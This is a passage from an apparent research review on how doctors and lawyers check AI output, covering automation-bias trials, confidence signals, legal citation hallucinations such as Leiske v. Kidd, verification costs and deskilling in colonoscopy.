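| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first, 80% for the list | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was right. Step-by-step reasoning worked best, and Spitzer and colleagues think this is because it helped radiologists judge whether to trust the diagnosis. The comparison with the list supports their view. A list of five can look complete, so a radiologist may stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

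Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis, so reading the reasoning didn't help them reject errors. They did better because they followed right diagnoses more often and received more of them, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three versions of GPT-4's answer were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. Radiologists also accepted a right diagnosis 94% of the time when the reasoning behind it was wrong, and 91% when it was right. They seem to have judged the diagnosis itself, with the reasoning making little difference.

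Citations might be a better kind of explanation, because a doctor can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an aid that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. For each question, they then read the aid's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

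Their reliance depended heavily on how they judged the sources:

| | Physician saw no supporting source | Physician saw at least one |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The left-hand column shows that physicians used citations well to reject wrong answers, though they also rejected good advice. The right-hand column shows that when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, about two thirds of the physicians who had been right gave up their answer. The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have found it convincing because they had already accepted the AI's answer. But the errors were the model's own, which makes them more realistic than planted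 ones.

Engineers could prevent many errors by having the tool check each citation and withhold or mark unsupported answers before the doctor sees them. When Chanda and colleagues pooled the ratings of three physicians per question, the aid was right on 92.9% of questions with a supporting source and 65.8% of those without. Citation checks would not stop wrong answers that have a plausible source, which are the ones physicians accept.

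### Answering before seeing the AI

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes a person stop and think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation. The simplest version for an AI aid withholds the AI's output until the doctor has recorded their own answer. If the two differ, the doctor has an obvious reason to check.

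*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in experiments where people make one decision at a time, forcing functions have reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations have. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three different forcing functions failed to reduce the AI's influence. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need the help most. People also tend to dislike forcing functions, and doctors who resent an extra step will probably type anything that gets them past it.

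Answering first shows doctors when they disagree with the AI, but not which of them is right. Every physician in the dermatology study answered first, and those who were right when the AI was wrong still gave up their correct answer in 17 of 48 cases. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first scored no better than those who saw the AI's opinion first.

If doctors must answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, they have to solve every case themselves, so the AI can't save time. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect if they saw them afterwards, which suggests that answering first may also make doctors reject good advice. Hospitals would do better to require this only for decisions where a wrong answer could do serious harm and doctors are reasonably accurate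 on their own.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

A confidence signal can direct doctors' attention to the AI recommendations most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. As a nudge, the other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a number and coloured light showing how far to trust it.

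According to the trial registration filed by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating would set the color of the light. The light would be red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but under 100%, and green only at 100%. Standard safety warnings would stay on screen even when the light was green.

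Building the nudge took both engineering and interface design.

| Part | What somebody had to decide | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | Which medical tests to measure ChatGPT on | Engineering |
| Confidence rating | Which models to ask, and how to combine their ratings | Engineering |
| Cut-offs | Where red becomes orange and orange becomes green | Both |
| Baseline display | To put the accuracy figure at the top of the panel, above the advice | Interface design |
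| Case display | To show a colour and a number next to the recommendation | Interface design |

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best direct evidence here for a remedy, because the trial randomly assigned practising doctors and planted known errors, but the true effect could be quite small. The score also covers all six cases, so some of the gain may come from physicians accepting good advice more readily. The two parts of the nudge appeared together, so either could have produced most of the gain.

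A bigger doubt is that GPT-5.1 both wrote the recommendations and was one of the three judges rating them. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%, GPT-5.1 rates a recommendation at 95%, and the other two models rate it at 80% and 74%. The average is 83%, so the light is orange. Without GPT-5.1's rating, the average would be 77% and the light would be red. The problem may have been mild in this trial, because researchers had inserted the errors and GPT-5.1 could have recognised them as wrong. In a clinic, the errors would be GPT-5.1's own, and it would be more likely to agree with them. Engineers could exclude its rating, but the other models might miss some of the same errors, so a hospital would still need to test the light on errors GPT-5.1 had made itself.

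A poor signal could be worse than none, because doctors may relax when the light isn't red. Suppose doctors catch 40% of the AI's errors without a signal. With one, they catch 80% of the errors marked red and only 10% of the rest. If f is the share of errors that the signal marks red, doctors catch more than before only when

0.8f + 0.1(1 − f) > 0.4

which means that f has to be above about 43%. A signal that marked 70% of errors red would raise the share caught to 59%, and one that marked 30% would lower it to 31%. Engineers can measure f before release. Only a trial with doctors can show how much they relax.

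### Do these experiments overstate the danger?

Experimenters set error rates far above what a hospital should tolerate. Half of the recommendations in the Lahore trials' flawed sets were wrong, as were 30% of the suggestions in the mammography study. The average drop in doctors' scores depends directly on that rate. If wrong advice lowers a doctor's score by 28 points on the cases it affects (twice the adjusted gap in the first trial), then an AI that is wrong half the time lowers the average score by 14 points, and one that is wrong in 2% of cases lowers it by about half a point.

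The doctors in these studies also had no patient to examine and little to lose. The finding that bonuses reduce over-reliance suggests that people check more when the result matters to them. One trial with real patients is mildly reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not tell notes by specialists who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't, so the specialists were probably not copying the chatbot's text wholesale. But the trial didn't measure what they did when the chatbot was wrong, and a doctor can accept a wrong diagnosis and still write it up in their own words.

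Rare errors may, however, be harder to notice. People tend to miss a larger share of the things they're looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments that found this effect. In one version, where only 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and combining more people's judgements didn't reduce the misses. These participants were labelling data, not reviewing medical advice, and even 10% is a high error rate for a medical AI. But the effect may also apply to doctors, since a doctor who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

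Both effects matter for the number of errors that reach patients. With a again as the AI's accuracy and c as the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, the errors left in every 1,000 cases are

1,000 × (1 − a) × (1 − c)

If an AI is wrong in half of 1,000 laboratory cases and doctors catch 60% of its errors, they miss 200. If it is wrong in 2% of 1,000 clinic cases and doctors still catch 60%, they miss eight. If they are less watchful because errors are rare, and catch only 20%, they miss 16. Laboratory results can therefore greatly overstate how many errors doctors miss in the clinic, but may understate the chance that they miss any particular error. That chance matters more for rare and dangerous mistakes.

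A hospital could measure this with the planted-error test suggested earlier, run at a realistic error rate. If ten radiologists each read 50 scans a day, and one scan in 100 has a planted error in the AI's output, together they would see about 100 planted errors in 20 working days. With a confidence signal on a randomly chosen half, the hospital could probably detect a rise in the share caught from 40% to 70%, but not from 40% to 50%. Somebody would have to remove every planted error before a report went out. The radiologists should be told about the test, which might make them more careful for the first few days, so the later weeks would be a better guide.

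## Checking AI output in legal work

Checking AI output should be easier in law than in medicine. Lawyers can check a court citation against existing records, and in a lawsuit the other side has good reason to do so. In medicine, it can take a year to find out whether a scan was read correctly, so hospitals may have to plant errors to learn how many their radiologists catch. However, looking up citations reveals only some of the errors in AI output.

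### What a lookup can and can't find

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for the American non-profit Free Law Project, sorts AI's legal mistakes into four kinds by how they can be detected. The table uses these four kinds and adds false quotations and missing cases.

| Mistake | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | The cited case does not exist | Looking up the citation |
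| False quotation | The judgment does not contain the quoted words | Searching the text of the judgment |
| Bad law | A later court overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated each case |
| Misdescribed ruling | A real case does not support the point | Reading the case |
| Missing case | The search never returned a contrary ruling | A new search |
| Weak argument | The brief concedes a point that the client needed | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

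UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that courts tend to draw a similar distinction between plain fakes and "trickier" misstatements of real cases. Software detects the plain fakes well. Free Law Project's program compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags the ones it can't find.

Software is much less reliable once it has to judge what a case says. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested automated checkers on 1,300 excerpts from briefs, into which the researchers had inserted errors. The best checker reached an F1 score of 68.8%. F1 combines recall, the share of bad citations that the checker flags, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct:

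F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A checker with 68.8% precision and recall would miss about three in ten bad citations, and about three in ten of its flags would be false alarms. All the systems had the most trouble with misrepresented content. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns that a lawyer who checks only whether a case exists, or who accepts a model's reasoning without checking it, may miss such errors. It argues that tools that separate easy citations from hard ones are still useful because they can cut the time a lawyer spends on review.

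Models can also state outdated law with high confidence. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that leading models did well on settled Indian contract law, but their rate of high-confidence errors peaked at 31.7% on newer changes to statutes. A lawyer could correct such an answer by checking the current statute, but has little reason to if the answer sounds certain.

Opposing lawyers can catch errors in a court filing, a safeguard that radiology lacks, but they may miss some. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places in one motion where lawyers had cited authorities that did not support the point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or did not contain the quoted words. The opposing lawyers had flagged only one of the eight. No opposing lawyer checks private advice to a client.

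### *Leiske v. Kidd*

In January 2026 a Delaware lawyer corrected an AI-assisted brief in a way that made its errors harder to find. The dispute was about the advance payment of legal fees. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will sets out what happened:

- On 22 January, the plaintiffs filed their brief.
- On 27 January, the defendants pointed out invented citations, invented quotations and false statements of law.
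- On 28 January, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using generative AI to revise the text and filing it without verifying the citations. The lawyer also filed a corrected brief, and the defendants listed the errors that remained in it.
- On 29 January, the lawyer replied that the cases were real and supported the arguments.

The correction had removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* to show that Delaware courts recognise that people who manage a company almost always have a financial stake aligned with it. Will found nothing like this in *Perconti*, which is about using a company's money for personal benefit.

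A citation lookup would have passed that sentence because the case exists. While the sentence was in quotation marks, software could have searched the judgment for the words and failed to find them. The correction removed the marks, which left software with no quotation to search for, and only somebody who read *Perconti* could then tell that the sentence was false.

Lawyers are also paid to read cases in their client's favour, so a misdescribed ruling, unlike an invented case, can pass for a bold argument. This may help explain why counsel could keep defending the brief after the defendants had listed its errors.

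The lawyer, Richard Rollo, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of the AI search tool he used, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. He had left the citation checks to a junior attorney and a paralegal. The court fined Rollo $2,500 but did not penalize the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

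Before deciding, Will asked Rollo what instructions the paralegal had received, which tools the checkers had used, whether any attorney had verified the cited text, and whether the paralegal's edits had reached the final brief. A human-factors engineer would ask similar questions in a task analysis. The last question matters because a check covers only the text that the checker saw. If a lawyer asks an AI system to condense an argument after the check, the system may introduce an error into the description of a case. A drafting tool could help by marking every sentence that has changed since somebody last compared it with its source.

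Corrections need checking too. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes an American lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked the AI system Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. Seven quotations in the filed brief were either missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them.

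### What the counts of court cases show

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is the best-known list of court decisions about hallucinated material. It records the kinds of error in each case. For *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, it lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one of false quotations and seven of misrepresented case law.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the latest total. Hicks reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, while more than 800, over a third, involve licensed lawyers. Vaquill, a company that used Charlotin's data, counts the American decisions involving a lawyer in its *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026).

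Others have made national counts. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists confirmed, suspected and disputed cases. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments, and Law360 Canada published a count of Canadian decisions.

| Place and period | Count | Lawyers and self-represented people |
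|---|---|---|
| World, to late November 2026 | 2,334 cases | Mostly self-represented; more than 800 involve lawyers |
| United States, lawyers only | 14 decisions in 2024, 207 in 2025, 361 in 2026 to 10 October | All involve a lawyer |
| UK, to 28 October 2026 | 100 entries | 64% self-represented, 18% lawyers, 18% mixed or unclear |
| England and Wales, 2026 to 26 November | At least 25 cases | No breakdown |
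| Canada, January 2024 to 10 March 2026 | 111 decisions citing 211 non-existent cases | No breakdown |

These counts measure different things. The Canadian count shows that a single decision can involve several invented cases. The Bureau's count includes undisclosed AI use and other problems with AI tools, such as a police officer using Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement meant to make a judge cry.

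None of the counts gives an error rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many filings contained a false citation and how many filings people prepared with AI. Nobody knows either number. Courts can't record errors that nobody noticed, and they don't write about all the others. In July 2025 Charlotin told the American broadcaster NPR that he suspected many more cases existed that courts and parties found too embarrassing to address (Michigan Public, 2025). By November 2026, he told Robert that there were not that many cases, "all things considered". Both could be true, since thousands of missed errors would still be a small share of all court filings.

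The counts also can't show whether lawyers are more careful than people representing themselves, as Lee points out. Suppose 64 self-represented people and 18 lawyers cited invented cases in their filings, but the self-represented people prepared 4,000 filings with AI and the lawyers prepared 1,000. The lawyers' rate would be higher, at 1.8% compared with 1.6%.

Self-represented people have fewer ways to check AI output than lawyers. Commercial citators require a paid subscription, and few litigants have a law librarian to ask. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) studied how Reddit users check legal advice from AI. In about 30 posts, a fifth of the total, users shared an AI system's answer to get feedback on it. Some users asked a second AI system instead, which may repeat the first one's mistake.

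The worldwide quarterly figures appear to be falling, but recent quarters are incomplete. According to Robert, the database had 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth by late November. Charlotin largely attributes the apparent fall to better models and tools. Vaquill found 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October, so it grew by 150 in about six weeks. At least 33 of the additions were decisions from earlier quarters, because only 117 cases date from the fourth.

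*Who Checks the Citations?* also found no consistent fall in citation hallucinations across eight generations of ChatGPT. Lawyers may be moving to tools that search real databases, which would reduce invented cases whether or not the underlying models improved. If so, more of the remaining errors would be misdescriptions of real rulings, which courts are less likely to notice and count.

We could learn more from a random sample of filings than from any of these lists. Suppose librarians looked up every citation in 1,000 randomly chosen filings from one court and found that five of the filings cited invented cases. The estimated rate would be 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The librarians could then read the cited cases in 100 of the filings to estimate how often lawyers misdescribe them, whether or not they used AI.

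### When checking takes longer than AI saves

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj of the University of Auckland argues that any efficiency gained from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so AI's net value to lawyers is often negligible. He reasons that AI systems are opaque and have no direct connection to reality, and that lawyers have overriding duties to be honest and not to mislead the court. He presents the argument as a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (University of Auckland, 2025).

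In a hypothetical example, a lawyer is preparing a brief with 20 citations. Finding and reading a case takes ten minutes, reading one that the AI has found also takes ten minutes, and confirming that a case exists takes one minute.

| Step | No AI | AI, lookup only | AI, full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and read 20 cases | 200 | – | – |
| Write the brief | 120 | – | – |
| Prompt the AI and edit its draft | – | 50 | 50 |
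| Confirm that each case exists | – | 20 | 20 |
| Read each case | – | – | 200 |
| Search for missing cases | – | – | 40 |
| Total | 320 | 70 | 310 |

AI saves ten minutes if the lawyer does a full check, and more than four hours if the lawyer does only a lookup. Nearly all of the larger saving comes from filing a brief without reading the cases it discusses. A lawyer under pressure will be very tempted to do only the lookup.

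Bad citations make the result worse. Let v be the minutes needed to check one citation, f the share of citations that turn out to be bad, and r the minutes needed to replace a bad one. The minutes saved are then

230 − 20 × (v + f × r)

where 230 is the saving before the lawyer checks any citations. With v = 11 and no bad citations, this gives the ten minutes in the table. If two of the 20 are bad and each takes 20 minutes to replace, the lawyer loses 30 minutes by using AI.

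The example depends heavily on its assumptions, especially the time needed to check a case. If the tool opened each judgment at the relevant passage and reading took four minutes instead of ten, v would fall to five, and the lawyer would save 90 minutes even with two bad citations. But a passage can seem to support a point that the rest of the judgment rejects.

The first column also assumes that lawyers working without AI read every case. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, says many litigators rely on headnotes (short summaries printed above a judgment) and on citations copied from old briefs. At three minutes a headnote, the brief without AI would take 180 minutes, far less than the fully checked AI version, but the comparison would be unfair because the lawyer would have met a lower standard.

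Slaw's other main objections are that checking is already part of a lawyer's job and that Yuvaraj has no data on how long it takes. Both are fair, but the first doesn't defeat the argument, because lawyers who have always checked juniors' work could still lose time if AI gave them more to check. A reader replied to the critique that a lawyer may spend a long time searching for a case that doesn't exist. A free lookup tool solves much of that problem, at least where it covers the court in question.

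The lawyer also has options beyond the three columns. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) lists five for when checking is time-consuming: decline the task, work without the tool, use it only for parts that are reliable and easy to check, check everything anyway, or check what is possible and accept the remaining risk. The third looks best here. The lawyer could find and read the cases unaided (200 minutes), have the AI write a draft from his or her notes (50 minutes), and compare the draft with the notes (20 minutes). This would take 270 minutes, saving 50, and the lawyer would have read every case. It would also save more time than using AI for both the research and the writing.

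*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) claims that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because the penalties for not checking outweigh the effort of checking. This is plausible for invented cases but less so for misdescribed rulings, because in the example reading a ruling takes ten times as long as confirming that a case exists, and the court may never notice the error.

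### Why trained people miss errors

Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, trained students to check AI output and then examined their work. After practising in class, the students wrote a report on self-driving vehicles, for which they could use AI. Of the 72 students, 28 let Alimardani include their assignments in the study, which he describes in LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales.

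Students rarely cited wholly invented sources. More often, they cited a real source for a claim it didn't support. One wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine in ten cars in urban areas, but the source's claim applied only to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

Alimardani's explanation is "verification drift", in which users start out cautious but gradually stop checking as they see one fluent and apparently accurate answer after another. The idea fits the concern that doctors become less watchful when errors are rare. But the study didn't measure how much students checked at the start and at the end, so the results could also reflect a shortage of time or students who never meant to check. The volunteers may also differ from the students who declined to take part.

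The study is better evidence of how long careful checking takes. Alimardani himself overlooked several errors when he first reviewed the assignments. He found them only after spending several hours on each assignment, comparing every claim with its source. A partner reviewing an associate's brief on the day of filing will rarely have that much time.

Encountering errors might prompt people to check AI output more than warnings do. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* includes a survey of 380 Indian law students, in which those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often. But checking more often could instead be why they found the fabrications.

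Checking is harder still when no public record exists. *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 lawyers about how they verify facts in non-litigation work, such as mergers and regulatory compliance. The lawyers compare clients' documents, official registers and outside reports, which may contradict each other. Existing software can detect that a contract lacks a warranty clause, but it struggles to detect that a statement about ownership in one agreement conflicts with the list of shareholders in another.

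The lawyers used generative AI for low-risk tasks such as drafting and polishing language. Concerns about accuracy, confidentiality and liability kept them from using it more to verify facts. Unlike looking up a case, checking facts with AI would require the lawyer to give the client's private documents to the software. Han and colleagues recommend systems that people can audit and that leave the judgement to the lawyer. In a merger, for example, a tool could show both ownership statements side by side, with a link to each document, and record which one the lawyer accepted and why.

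In interviews, lawyers may describe their work as more careful than it is. Thirteen of the 18 had two years' experience or less, and the researchers found them through personal contacts. Senior lawyers who sign off other people's work might have raised different problems.

### Experiments with tools and displays

The experiments on legal work give AI more credit than Yuvaraj does. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, randomly assigned upper-level law students to one of three conditions:

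- Vincent AI, a legal research tool that uses retrieval
- o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering
- no AI

Both tools improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of between 50% and 130%. The students did especially well with AI at drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The reasoning model deepened their analysis, while the retrieval tool did not add hallucinations. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that a product combining the two could do better.

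Gains of that size are hard to reconcile with a negligible net value. But the students' times include only the checking they chose to do, and their mistakes could not harm a judge or client. Graders may also miss a misdescribed case in a persuasive letter, as Alimardani did when he first read his students' reports. Both tools date from 2024, so today's products may save more time and produce fewer fabrications. To test Yuvaraj's claim directly, researchers would need to repeat the trial, require participants to read every cited case, and count the misdescribed cases that remained.

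How a tool displays its output can matter as much as whether a lawyer uses AI at all. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave 206 law students a task based on legal complaints (*Building a Better Lawyer*, a discussion paper from Harvard's law and economics centre). Each student had AI-generated summaries, AI-generated highlighting in the complaints, both or neither.

| Display | Result compared with no AI |
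|---|---|
| Highlighting | 30% less time, with no loss of measured quality |
| Summary | No change |
| Both | More efficient, but less so than highlighting alone |

Adding the summary therefore reduced the benefit. One likely reason is that a summary is another document to read, and a careful reader still has to compare it with the original. Highlighting keeps the reader in the original text and makes the important parts faster to find. The experiment did not test this explanation, but the result gives designers reason not to assume that an extra feature is harmless because users can ignore it.

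If highlighting also cut the time needed to read a judgment by 30%, the full check in the example would take 250 minutes instead of 310. Judgments differ from complaints, however, and a lawyer who reads only the highlighted passages may miss the paragraph that limits the ruling. A tool that highlights passages supporting the lawyer's point should also highlight those against it. Designers would then have to test whether users notice contrary passages that the AI has not highlighted.

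Some lawyers may not realise that they are reading AI output. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the Guardian, describes an English prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI response to an internet search. A lawyer who has never opened a chatbot can make this mistake, so a firm's rules on approved AI tools may not prevent it. The search company could label AI answers more clearly and link each case name to the judgment, or leave out the case name when it can't find a judgment.

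### Who tests legal tools with their users

Bell, Schneiders and colleagues (2026) say in *Augmenting Legal Work* that there are few studies of how professionals are adapting to AI in their daily work, that few of those are about law, and that researchers in law, AI, HCI and psychology can be out of touch with one another. They organised a half-day workshop in June to bring legal and HCI experts together, with themes including quality assurance and "safety-by-design". The call for participants named HCI and AI researchers but not human-factors specialists, although one organiser lists human factors as a research interest.

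No regulator appears to require the makers of legal research tools to run usability tests like those for medical devices. The nearest equivalent may be the European Union's AI Act, which treats AI as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. The high-risk category doesn't cover a law firm's own research software. For tools outside that category, the duties fall mainly on the lawyer who uses the tool and on the firm.

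This leaves courts to ask how the work was designed after something has gone wrong. In *Leiske*, Will ordered the firm to describe its AI policies, how it had communicated them, and its training and technological safeguards. A device regulator would want similar information before a product went on sale. A court is also limited to questioning the firm in front of it, though the same research tool may be producing the same error at hundreds of other firms.

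A publisher or a large firm could run a test without waiting for a rule. Thirty lawyers could each work to a realistic deadline to check a practice brief in which researchers had planted invented cases, false quotations and four misdescribed rulings. Half of the lawyers would see the AI tool's normal display, and half would see each sentence beside the passage that supposedly supports it. Each group would check 60 misdescribed rulings in total, which would probably be enough to detect a rise in the share caught from 40% to 70%. The test should also record how long each lawyer took, because busy lawyers may stop using a display that helps them catch more errors but doubles their checking time.

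## Whether relying on AI weakens the skills needed to check it

Lawyers can catch a misdescribed ruling only by reading the case well, and they learn to do that by reading many cases. If AI does more of the reading, the skill may weaken, which would lower c, the share of the AI's errors that the professional corrects. In the earlier example of an AI with 90% accuracy, a doctor who corrected half of its errors and spoiled 5% of its right answers raised accuracy to 90.5%. If the doctor's skill slips so that c is 40%, accuracy drops to 89.5%, which is worse than using the AI alone, even though the AI has not improved.

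Both sides can cite this result. Emanuel and colleagues already count skill loss as a reason to let AI work alone. Human-factors specialists would say the hospital should redesign the work so that doctors keep the skill, because somebody has to take over when the software fails or the patient is unusual. The choice between these approaches depends partly on whether skills decay, how quickly, and whether practice prevents it.

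### Bainbridge's argument

Human-factors specialists cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" on the difficulty of monitoring a machine, but the paper is also about skill. She argued that operators in computer-controlled industrial plants keep the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate, which are often the hardest, but get less practice.

Manual skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent months watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn which actions work by trying them and seeing the result. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, experience their successors would lack. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because their operators rarely intervene.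 She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, if that is not possible, practise on a simulator.

The argument applies only partly to AI aids. A radiologist using one still looks at every scan, whereas a plant operator may not touch the controls for weeks. But if the radiologist only glances at the image and accepts the AI's answer, counting signed reports overstates how much practice they are getting.

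### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and no longer needing it

A doctor has lost a skill if they now perform a task worse unaided than they once did. To detect this, researchers have to test the same doctors before and after they start using AI. A trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skill. Researchers can't detect this with a before-and-after test because there is no earlier performance to compare, so they would have to compare trainees who learned with AI to trainees who learned without it.

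Doctors may also stop needing a skill. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, says he once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to 20 years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

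Chehade's example is a good reason not to preserve every old skill, but it applies less well to the skill of checking. Doctors stop needing to check an AI only when its errors no longer matter, and a hospital needs people who can recognise those errors to tell when that has happened.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Researchers judge doctors by the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI aids mark possible growths on the live video.

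*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. It covers procedures that 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months before the aid was introduced and the three months after. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

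In procedures done without AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before AI was introduced and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

The study did not randomly assign centres to adopt AI or compare them with centres that had not adopted it, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 procedures in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The doctors may also have been more rushed, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

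The fall was also larger among the five female doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall fall would have been about 2 points instead of 6. Because the result depends so much on five people, it could partly reflect an unusually good first period. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, though these were too rare for a firm conclusion.

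On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 points, so the rate on those days should have been well above the original 28.4%. The data can't show whether the doctors had become less attentive on all days or a change in patients or workload had lowered detection on all days.

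If the doctors had become less attentive, trials that compare AI with doctors who already use it would overstate the AI's benefit. A researcher who had data only from the second period would report that AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, although the doctors had done at least as well before AI was introduced. The same bias could affect the case for autonomous AI, which relies on comparisons with doctors.

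Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because these doctors had decades of experience and still did nearly half of their procedures without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and focused, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. If the problem is attention, it might be reversed much faster than a loss of skill.

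### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian trial that removed the AI altogether after a period of use. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after that period. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

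| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each procedure, because those with the highest detection rates did a larger share of the procedures in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in the Polish doctors' unaided work may be temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other days at the time.

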